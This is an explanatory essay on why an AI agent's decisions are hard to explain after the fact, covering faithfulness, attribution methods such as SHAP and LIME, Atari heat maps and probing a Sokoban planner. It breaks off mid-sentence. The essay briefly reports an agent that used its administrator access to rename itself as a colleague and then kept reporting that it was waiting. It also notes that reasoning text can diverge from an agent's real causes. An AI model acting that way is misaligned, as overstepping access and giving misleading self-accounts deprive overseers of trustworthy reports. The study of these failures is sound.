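# Why It Is Hard to Explain an AI Agent's Decisions After the Fact

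## What it takes to explain an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. Some agents are networks that play video games, and many of the newer ones are language models that can search databases, send email or run code. Explaining an agent's decision after the fact means saying why it took that action and not another. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace the answer to a line of code. But an agent's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, often billions of them, and no single number corresponds to a written rule.

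In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model agent to handle refund requests. On 5 April a customer writes that her kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The agent queries the shop's order database, which returns a record showing that the kettle was ordered on 3 March and delivered on 9 March, and that the customer has had four earlier refunds. The agent then emails her that the 30-day refund window has closed. The order is 33 days old, but under the shop's rules the window starts at delivery, which was only 27 days ago.

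The customer complains, and the shop's manager opens the transcript, which is the full sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and tool results in one run. (Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the working a language model writes before it answers or acts.) She finds the line "Order placed more than 30 days ago, so not eligible." That may be the full reason for the refusal, or the four earlier refunds may have tipped the decision without being mentioned in the reasoning text. Whatever she concludes will be a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced afterwards by a method that did not make the decision. The same is true of the agent's answer if she types "why did you refuse?", because the model runs again over the transcript plus her question and writes whatever its training makes likely at that point. Nothing in that procedure ensures that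 the answer reflects the computation that produced the refusal.

### From text to action

A language model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that assigns it a list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens next in a transformer, the standard design for such models. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a component called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the list at "leaks" can pick up something from the list at "kettle". A feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both components add their results to the list and leave the old contents in the sum:

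$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feedforward}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the list at position $i$ after layer $l$. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The agent's actions are also text. To look up an order, the model writes a request token by token in an agreed format. The surrounding software, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the query and adds the result to the text. The model writes the refusal email the same way.

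The lists of numbers in between are activations. The network computes each one at a single layer and position while it processes an input. A representation is the way activations encode some piece of information, such as the fact that the kettle arrived on 9 March. Ferrando and colleagues, like many researchers, use the two words interchangeably. It helps to distinguish them because anyone with access to the model can print its activations, but working out what they represent is most of the difficulty. Models also produce a great many activations. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) recorded 63 activations of 5,376 numbers each for every token that Google's Gemma-3-27B processed. That makes about 339,000 numbers per token, or about 339 million for an email and a database record totalling a thousand tokens.

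A game-playing network does much the same from pixels. In a common setup for Atari games, the input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey dots, which makes 28,224 brightness values. Layers of the network turn these into activations, and the last layer scores each joystick move. The agent makes a move, the game produces a new screen, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, adjusting its internal numbers so that moves leading to a higher game score become more likely. The result is a policy, the learned mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does next. The refund agent also has a policy in this sense, and the shop's written refund rules are only one of its inputs.

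### Why the numbers are hard to read

Nobody chose the model's internal encoding. Training rewards good outputs, regardless of which encoding produces them. The interpretability researchers Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare models to living organisms because the mechanisms of both "emerge without being intentionally programmed".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument for why the individual entries in the lists of numbers that stand for words are arbitrary. If we scramble every list with the same reversible mixing of its entries, and build the reverse mixing into the weights that read the lists, the network gives exactly the same outputs even though the individual entries are completely different. So a single entry need not mean anything, but a direction, which is a particular combination of many entries, can. For example, starting from the list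 for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". A direction or unit that stands for one recognisable concept is called an internal feature. Because a direction usually involves many units, the information is spread across all of them.

The scrambling argument fails in one place, inside the feed-forward blocks, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry there separately. These entries, which researchers call neurons, might therefore each have their own meaning, but often they seem not to. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, in an image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

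The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, where two features share a single number. For example, the number might be +1 when a customer reports a fault, −1 when she threatens legal action, and 0 when she does neither. A later layer can recover the first feature by keeping only positive values, and the second by flipping the sign and doing the same. This fails when a customer does both, because +1 and −1 cancel and neither feature registers. If each occurs independently in one email out of a hundred, both occur in only one out of ten thousand, so rare features can share space with few errors. Sharing causes more trouble for an investigator. In this example, the best linear readout, a rescaling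 of the number plus a constant, captures only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a simple readout therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a neuron responding to several features is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. In a counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features are stored on perpendicular directions, and both directions are then turned by 45 degrees. Every neuron now responds to both features, although the directions don't overlap. Late in 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reopened the question of whether single neurons can be interpreted.

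### Four meanings of "why"

Even if the manager had a record of every activation, she would still have to decide what she is asking. "Why did it refuse?" can mean at least four different questions, and evidence that answers one can be useless for another.

She may want to know which inputs mattered. An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The simplest way to get one is to remove a token and measure how far the probability of the output falls, which Ferrando and colleagues write as $f_w(\mathbf{x}) - f_w(\mathbf{x}_{-x_i})$ for output $w$ and token $i$. To do this, she needs the exact input and a model that she can run again. From a high score for "3 March", she could learn that the order date mattered, but not whether the agent had used the wrong rule or miscounted under the right one.

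An engineer who has to repair the agent needs to know which computation ran. The network may have compared two dates, or it may have matched the case to something like "frequent claimant, refuse". Finding out requires the model's weights and activations. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in the activations. If a probe can recover the number of earlier refunds, the network has encoded that number but may not use it. To test whether it does, the engineer needs an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see whether behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a network's computation on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract a feature better than chance. Near the top, changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account correctly predicts the results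 of experiments that were not used to build it.

Someone who asks why an agent acted as it did may also want to know what it took to be true, or what it was aiming at. The agent might have treated the window as running from the order date while otherwise applying the rules as written. Or it might have had the dates right and a learned tendency to keep refunds low. Both would produce the same email, so this transcript alone cannot show which explanation is right. Calling the first a belief and the second an aim summarises how the agent will act across many cases, and does not assume that a network has either in the human sense. Testing the explanations therefore requires cases in which they predict different actions, such as a kettle ordered last week by a customer with four earlier refunds. One way to produce such cases is resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in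 a transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see how its actions vary. Reasoning text can suggest which explanations to test but cannot establish which is right, because, as *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) warns, it is self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour.

The customer may just want to know who is answerable. Somebody wrote the agent's instructions, somebody gave it authority to refuse without review, and a company trained the model. The evidence for who is answerable is mostly about people and software, and an outsider can use it only if the system leaves trustworthy records, a property called auditability. Responsibility is easy to assign wrongly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed agent runs, including 58 by a hand-built team of agents. In 26 of the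 58, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed one of the other agents for most of these failures.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what actually caused the decision, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. People will believe "Your order is more than 30 days old", but an investigator needs to know whether the order's age caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation most harmful when it has legal consequences. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Confabulation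 is the term for a system producing fluent but false statements about causes or contents without detecting that they are false.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that readers judge an explanation by how well it fits the steps they consider correct, whether or not the model got the answer right. Measuring whether explanations make people better at their jobs does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions,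 even though the highlights did not show how the model reached its answers.

One can test an explanation by changing the cause it names and rerunning the agent. A faithful explanation predicts the result. If the order date caused the refusal, changing only that date to 20 March should produce a refund. If the earlier refunds caused it, the agent should keep refusing until someone changes the refund count from four to zero. Because the model draws its tokens at random, one rerun proves little. Suppose the agent refuses in 93 of 100 reruns with the original record, in 90 of 100 with the later order date, and in 12 of 100 with the refund count at zero. The line about the order date in the reasoning text was then a poor guide to the cause.

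This counterfactual test has limits. If the date and the refund count were each enough to cause the refusal, changing only one would leave the refusal in place, and a hasty investigator would conclude that neither mattered. The investigator must change both together to see their effect. Passing the test is also provisional, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes, because the explanation may fail on the next edit. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. They propose assessing how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input instead. There is no settled way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely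 on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

### From one decision to a whole run

So far the refusal has been a single output from a single input, which Chaduvula and colleagues write as $y = f(x)$. An agent's run is a sequence of triples $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, one for each step $t$, where $s_t$ is the agent's internal state, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $o_t$ is what it observes as a result. The run succeeds or fails as a whole, and the cause of a failure can lie many steps before the end. This is likely with a language model because it computes each new token from all the text before it. *SIRCA* (2026) describes how an error at one step can stay in that text and affect later actions before anyone notices. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program often halts with an error message at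 the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on.

In one run that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If someone asked why it was waiting at turn 60, the answer "because it has sent a question and nobody has replied" might well pass the counterfactual test for that step, but it would be useless to anyone trying to understand the failure.

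Across 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half the records, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In 37 of the 88 runs compared with human labels, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. The human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the study looked for the earliest deviation that led to it. "The step that caused the failure" could mean either.

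The counterfactual test is also complicated by the environment, which responds to what the agent does. If the refund agent had sent a different query, the database would have returned a different record, and the rest of the saved transcript would no longer apply. A proper rerun therefore needs a live or simulated environment that can respond to actions the agent didn't take in the original run. *SIRCA* avoids replaying the run by having a language model propose a repair to a suspect step and then judge whether it would have prevented the failure. This takes far less work, but the result is the model's judgement of what would have happened rather than an observation. Restoring the agent's own state also fails to undo some actions. In the Alex Turner run, the account would have kept its new name even if the agent had been restored to the moment before its mistake.

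## Attribution scores for Atari players and an airline-booking agent

Attribution methods explain one output at a time, such as a joystick move or a refusal email, and do not address the problem of long runs. Researchers first used them to explain image classifiers and later applied them to agents.

### How the methods score an input

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, with the brightest colours on the pixels that matter most to the output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes several ways to make one for a game-playing network. An investigator can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a move changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. She can also blur a small patch of the screen, or paint over a whole object, such as an enemy, in the background colour, and measure how much the scores shift. These methods can produce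 different maps. If a network responds to the presence of a ball but not to its exact shade, the gradient at the ball will be close to zero, but painting over the ball will change the move.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works on text and tables as well as images. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For the refund agent, LIME would delete random sets of phrases from the email and the order record and measure the probability of a refusal each time. The score for "four earlier refunds" would be that phrase's coefficient in the formula. The scores depend on how the copies are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

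Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP that removes some of this freedom. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payout is the model's output. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the score for input $i$ is

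$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is how much the output changes when input $i$ is added to the inputs already known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ when all the inputs are added in random order. So the score is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, over every possible order.

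Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only this formula has both of two further properties. An absent input scores zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score does not fall. They also worked out how LIME must weight its altered copies for its linear fit to return Shapley values. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with every input. Twenty phrases give more than a million subsets, so practical software works from a sample.

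### What a score leaves open

Suppose the refund agent refuses whenever the order is more than 30 days old or the customer has several earlier refunds. We can write this rule as $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, where each input is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Both conditions hold for this customer, and neither holds for the baseline customer. Starting from the baseline, if we switch $x_1$ to 1 first, the output changes from 0 to 1, and switching $x_2$ afterward adds nothing. If we switch $x_2$ first, it accounts for the whole change. Averaging over the two sequences gives each input a score of 1/2. But, as in the earlier case of two sufficient causes, removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

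Now suppose the agent refuses only when both conditions hold. Whichever input is added last moves the output from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2, but now removing either input would get the customer her refund. She probably wants to know whether she would have been paid if her earlier refunds had not been on file. The answer is no under the first rule and yes under this one, even though the scores are identical.

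It is also hard to define a model's output "when only the inputs in $S$ are known", because most models cannot run with part of their input missing. The method has to fill in the missing values and average over the results. The conditional version uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, while the interventional version draws values without regard to the known inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much this choice matters with a model that returns its first input, $f = x_1$. The second input always copies the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the average outputs are as follows.

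| Known inputs | Conditional version | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever input is added first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25, even though the model ignores $x_2$. In the interventional version, $x_1$ adds 0.5 whether it is added first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.

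Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model, because the aim is to explain what the model does with its inputs. They also think the approximation Lundberg and Lee used for SHAP was better than their definition of it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but found those hard to compute, so they approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the interventional version.

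The conditional score is still useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions carry information about a customer's race, even if the model does not use race directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each score. Conditional scores require a further model of how the inputs relate to one another, which may be wrong. Interventional scores require running the original model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$ in the copying example. For the shop, these could include a kettle delivered before it was ordered, which the agent was not trained to handle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing Shapley scores state which version they computed.

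Near-duplicate inputs also cause problems when people compare models. Two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs in such a pair. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it is unstable, while a ranking that leaves the pair unordered is incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

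Attribution scores can differ between models even without duplicates. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, trained several accurate models on simulated credit scores from a known formula with four independent inputs. Under the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments, with average SHAP values of 25 and 24. For one neural network the order was reversed, at 22.6 and 25.4. SHAP may have described the network correctly, since the network may have learned a slightly different function from the formula, but it would be a mistake to read these SHAP values as facts about credit.

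### Testing heat maps over Atari agents

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known tactic is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. Heat maps from trained agents often highlight the tunnel, but they alone don't show that the agent has learned to aim for it.

Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers drew such conclusions and how often they checked them. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used heat maps as evidence about game-playing agents. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to show where the agent was focusing, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. The researchers gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. Some of the others would be hard to test. One paper described a diver in the submarine game Seaquest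 as "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Another said that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", based on its heat map shifting from the cars to a counter near the end of a race.

Making a heat map involves changing pixels, for example by blurring a patch of the screen, and watching the network's output. The game could never produce a screen with a blurred patch, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real situations. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which an experimenter can move the bricks or enemies and have the game draw the resulting screen. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and derived predictions from three interpretations of the heat maps.

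If the Breakout agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright patch on the heat map should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle had been on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The brightness therefore depended partly on the tunnel's position. This undermines the heat map as evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels, but it does not rule out that the agent did, because the experiment measured the brightness of the moved tunnel and not where the agent sent the ball.

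In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's own character. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each edit changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the score did matter, as the heat map suggested. But the score's brightness followed nearly the same course whatever the researchers did to it, even when the agent played badly, so someone watching the heat map could not have told which edits would ruin the agent's play. Across the three kinds of heat map they tested, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

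The remaining prediction concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed to brighten as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and brightness, but their figures are a little less clear-cut. In the maps made by blurring, all five enemies tended to be brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13. The maps did show a weak pattern, but distance does not seem to have caused it.

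These tests covered only two games and one agent design, so they don't establish how often such readings are wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. For example, one of the three tested claims in their survey came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their visualisations that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They tested this by placing an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it.

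### Random networks and an impossibility theorem

An easier check needs no game simulator. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and regenerated the heat map. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient map, was among the methods found to be insensitive to the network and its training data.

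That verdict depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) created images containing two objects and trained each network to classify them by only one of the objects. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Passing or failing on one dataset therefore does not establish whether a method is reliable in general.

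*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that using attribution scores to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing, a limit that better images cannot remove. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

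Two hypothetical fraud models with a single input, a customer's number of earlier refunds, show how this can happen. The baseline is zero refunds. In one model, the risk score climbs steadily from 0 to 10 as refunds go from zero to four, and keeps climbing. In the other, it climbs from 0 to 12 at three refunds, drops to 10 at four, and keeps dropping. For a customer with four refunds, completeness requires the refund count to get an attribution score of 10 in both models. A fifth refund would raise her risk score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the attribution score doesn't distinguish the two cases. With many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attribution scores, and the theorem also needs linearity.

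The result shows only that these methods can fail this badly. It does not cover linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, or plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that would answer it. For example, an investigator who wants to know what a fifth refund would do can give the model a customer with five refunds.

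### The airline-booking agent

In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution on ordinary predictions with attribution on language model agents. For the ordinary case, they trained two small classifiers to distinguish information technology job adverts from others. They then altered the adverts slightly and checked whether the most important words kept the same ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network.

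The higher figure measures stability, which an unfaithful method can also have, although Chaduvula and colleagues treat it as a sign that attribution is reliable for static prediction. A method that returned the same list of words for every model would score a perfect 1. Logistic regression is also an easy model to explain. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so an engineer can read the weights directly. A SHAP score for its raw output is little more than an input's weight times the input's distance from its average.

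The agents worked on two existing collections of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, a language model handles 50 customer requests by searching for flights and changing or cancelling bookings. In AssistantBench, an agent browses the web to complete 33 research tasks. GPT-5 then read every transcript, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and checked it for six kinds of fault. One was inconsistent state tracking, such as working from an outdated constraint or mixing up two items. GPT-5 flagged this in 53% of the failed airline runs and 19% of the successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Of the flagged runs, 38% succeeded, compared with 74% of the others.

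Those percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. Elsewhere the study counts 22 failures and 28 successes among the same 50 runs. If three failures were mistakenly counted as successes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5, depending on how many of the three were flagged. The flag would still be more common among failures, but the evidence is weak. A standard exact test gives about a 3% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, and the study tested six kinds of fault, which gave it six chances to find such a gap. In AssistantBench, only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success, which the study reports as an infinite ratio. If two of the failed runs were picked at random, neither would be flagged about a quarter of the time.

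This result depends heavily on the judge's labels. Wang and colleagues compared their annotating model with human labels, but Chaduvula and colleagues report no such comparison and acknowledge that the judge is subjective. GPT-5 did not see the official outcomes, but a transcript can make a failure obvious, which may make the judge more likely to report faults. Even perfect labels would show only a correlation, because a difficult request could both confuse the agent's record-keeping and make the run fail for some other reason. To test whether the mistaken record caused the failure, an investigator would have to correct the record and resample the run.

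A more basic problem with the SHAP comparison is that the researchers never applied SHAP to the agent. They used GPT-5 to give each airline run six yes-or-no labels, trained a logistic regression to predict success from the labels, and computed SHAP values for the regression. The scores therefore describe how the regression used GPT-5's labels rather than how the agent made its decisions. Matching the request ranked highest at 0.47, followed by state tracking at 0.42 and correct use of tools at 0.41. However, GPT-5 had flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). The researchers suggest that these were minor errors the agent could recover from.

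Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution cannot locate what went wrong in a particular run, whereas the labelled transcripts can. But no method could have identified a step from the six labels given for each run, because they don't record individual steps, while GPT-5 had the whole transcript. A fairer test would score the parts of the agent's context at a single step, to see, for instance, which earlier message led it to cancel one booking and not another. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that this could be informative if the investigator also knows which other actions were available and what the agent had recorded so far. They propose a Minimal Explanation Packet to keep such evidence with the explanation. Attribution graphs extend the scoring to the network's internal features. With either approach, the investigator would still have to choose the right step in a long run.

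### Rationalisation or idealisation

Some critics think post-hoc methods are misconceived, even when people use them carefully. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. LIME's linear formula, for example, is simpler than the network's computation and disagrees with it on some inputs. If the two always agreed, people could use the formula instead of the network. On this view, the explanation is a rationalisation of a decision that came about in some other way, and it gives people a false sense that they understand the system.

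Philosophers who defend these methods accept that the explanation differs from the model, but argue that it can still give understanding. Scientists rely on models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and exerted no pull on each other, yet students still learn from it why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. These falsehoods, called idealisations, make the model simple enough to follow, mark some details as unimportant for the purpose, and bring out one causal pattern among many.

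LIME can do something similar. In one demonstration with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, LIME's explanation greyed out the animal and left the snow in the background visible. The classifier's computation was nothing like a linear formula over image patches, but the explanation was still useful because it correctly showed that the classifier would probably fail on a husky standing in snow.

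This is a good answer to the claim that no simplified explanation can help, but it doesn't show that any particular one does. Physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, at high pressures for example, and have a more accurate equation to use instead. LIME can measure how well its formula matches the model on the altered copies, which gives some idea of the formula's limits near one input. A heat map usually comes with no information about its limits. An idealisation also has to be right about the pattern it highlights, whatever else it distorts. Anyone can check the wolf explanation by giving the model a photo of a husky in the snow. The Breakout explanation failed the equivalent check when the researchers moved the wall.

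## Finding the plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

Heat maps score what is already on the screen, so they cannot show what a network has computed about its future moves. Researchers have to examine the network's activations to find that. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and found a plan that they could both read and change.

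### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The version in this study has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Game programs often handle such problems by trying out sequences of moves in a built-in simulator. This agent had no built-in simulator or search procedure. It is model-free, which means that it learned from rewards alone and nobody gave it a model of what each move does to the board. Its network, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three layers. Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board in each grid. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each update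 is called a tick. The stored numbers carry over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across moves. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of the puzzles in a test set it had never seen.

The network solved more of the harder puzzles when researchers forced it to stand still for the first few steps, which gave it extra ticks of computation before it had to act. This looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore used a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

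### Decoding where the boxes will go

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already thought of. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, so the researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares. They chose two: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers let it finish each game before labelling the squares.

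For each square, the probe takes the list $g$ of 32 numbers that one layer stores there and computes a score for each of the five answers:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights for answer $k$. The probe multiplies each stored number by its weight, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training on 3,000 games adjusted the weights so that the probe's answers matched the labels as closely as possible. The probe has only 160 weights, so it can compute little of a Sokoban strategy itself. As a check, the researchers also trained a baseline probe on the contents of the square instead of the network's activations.

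The agent will never again push a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about nine times in ten. To avoid rewarding this, Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms for each of the five answers and then averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. On 1,000 new games, the probe for box pushes scored 0.93 at the second layer, and its baseline scored 0.25. For the agent's own movements, the scores were 0.86 and 0.23.

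That baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square are a poor guide to where boxes will go. A fairer comparison gives both probes the surrounding 3-by-3 patch. The baseline for box pushes then doubles to 0.52, while the score from the activations barely rises, to 0.95. So the activations at a single square already contain nearly all the information about box pushes that the probe can get from the whole patch.

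Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes that had access to a whole layer and 64 times as many weights predicted the move a given number of steps ahead only a little better than their baseline did. The researchers call this hypothesis falsified, which is a bit strong because a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in some other form, as with the two features that share a single number.

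### How the plan changes between ticks

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first decoded route takes a box down a narrow corridor to the nearest target, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. When the researchers added a wall across a decoded route mid-game, the arrows shifted to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some levels.

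Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The examples were selected from levels the researchers built to make plans easy to see, but two measurements support the interpretation. In 1,000 games in which the agent stood still for the first five steps, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the ticks went by.

The other measurement used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the network searches backward from the far end, longer corridors should take more ticks. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long.

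Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same design sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Training encourages this circling, which gives the network more ticks before it makes a move that it cannot undo. Someone watching a replay might attribute it to confusion.

### Rewriting the plan

None of this shows that the decoded plan controls the agent. As with the count of earlier refunds, the network may encode the plan without using it. The probe may also rely on activations that merely vary together with the ones that matter. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. Each $w_k$ is a direction in the activations, so adding it at a square should make the network treat $k$ as the answer for that square:

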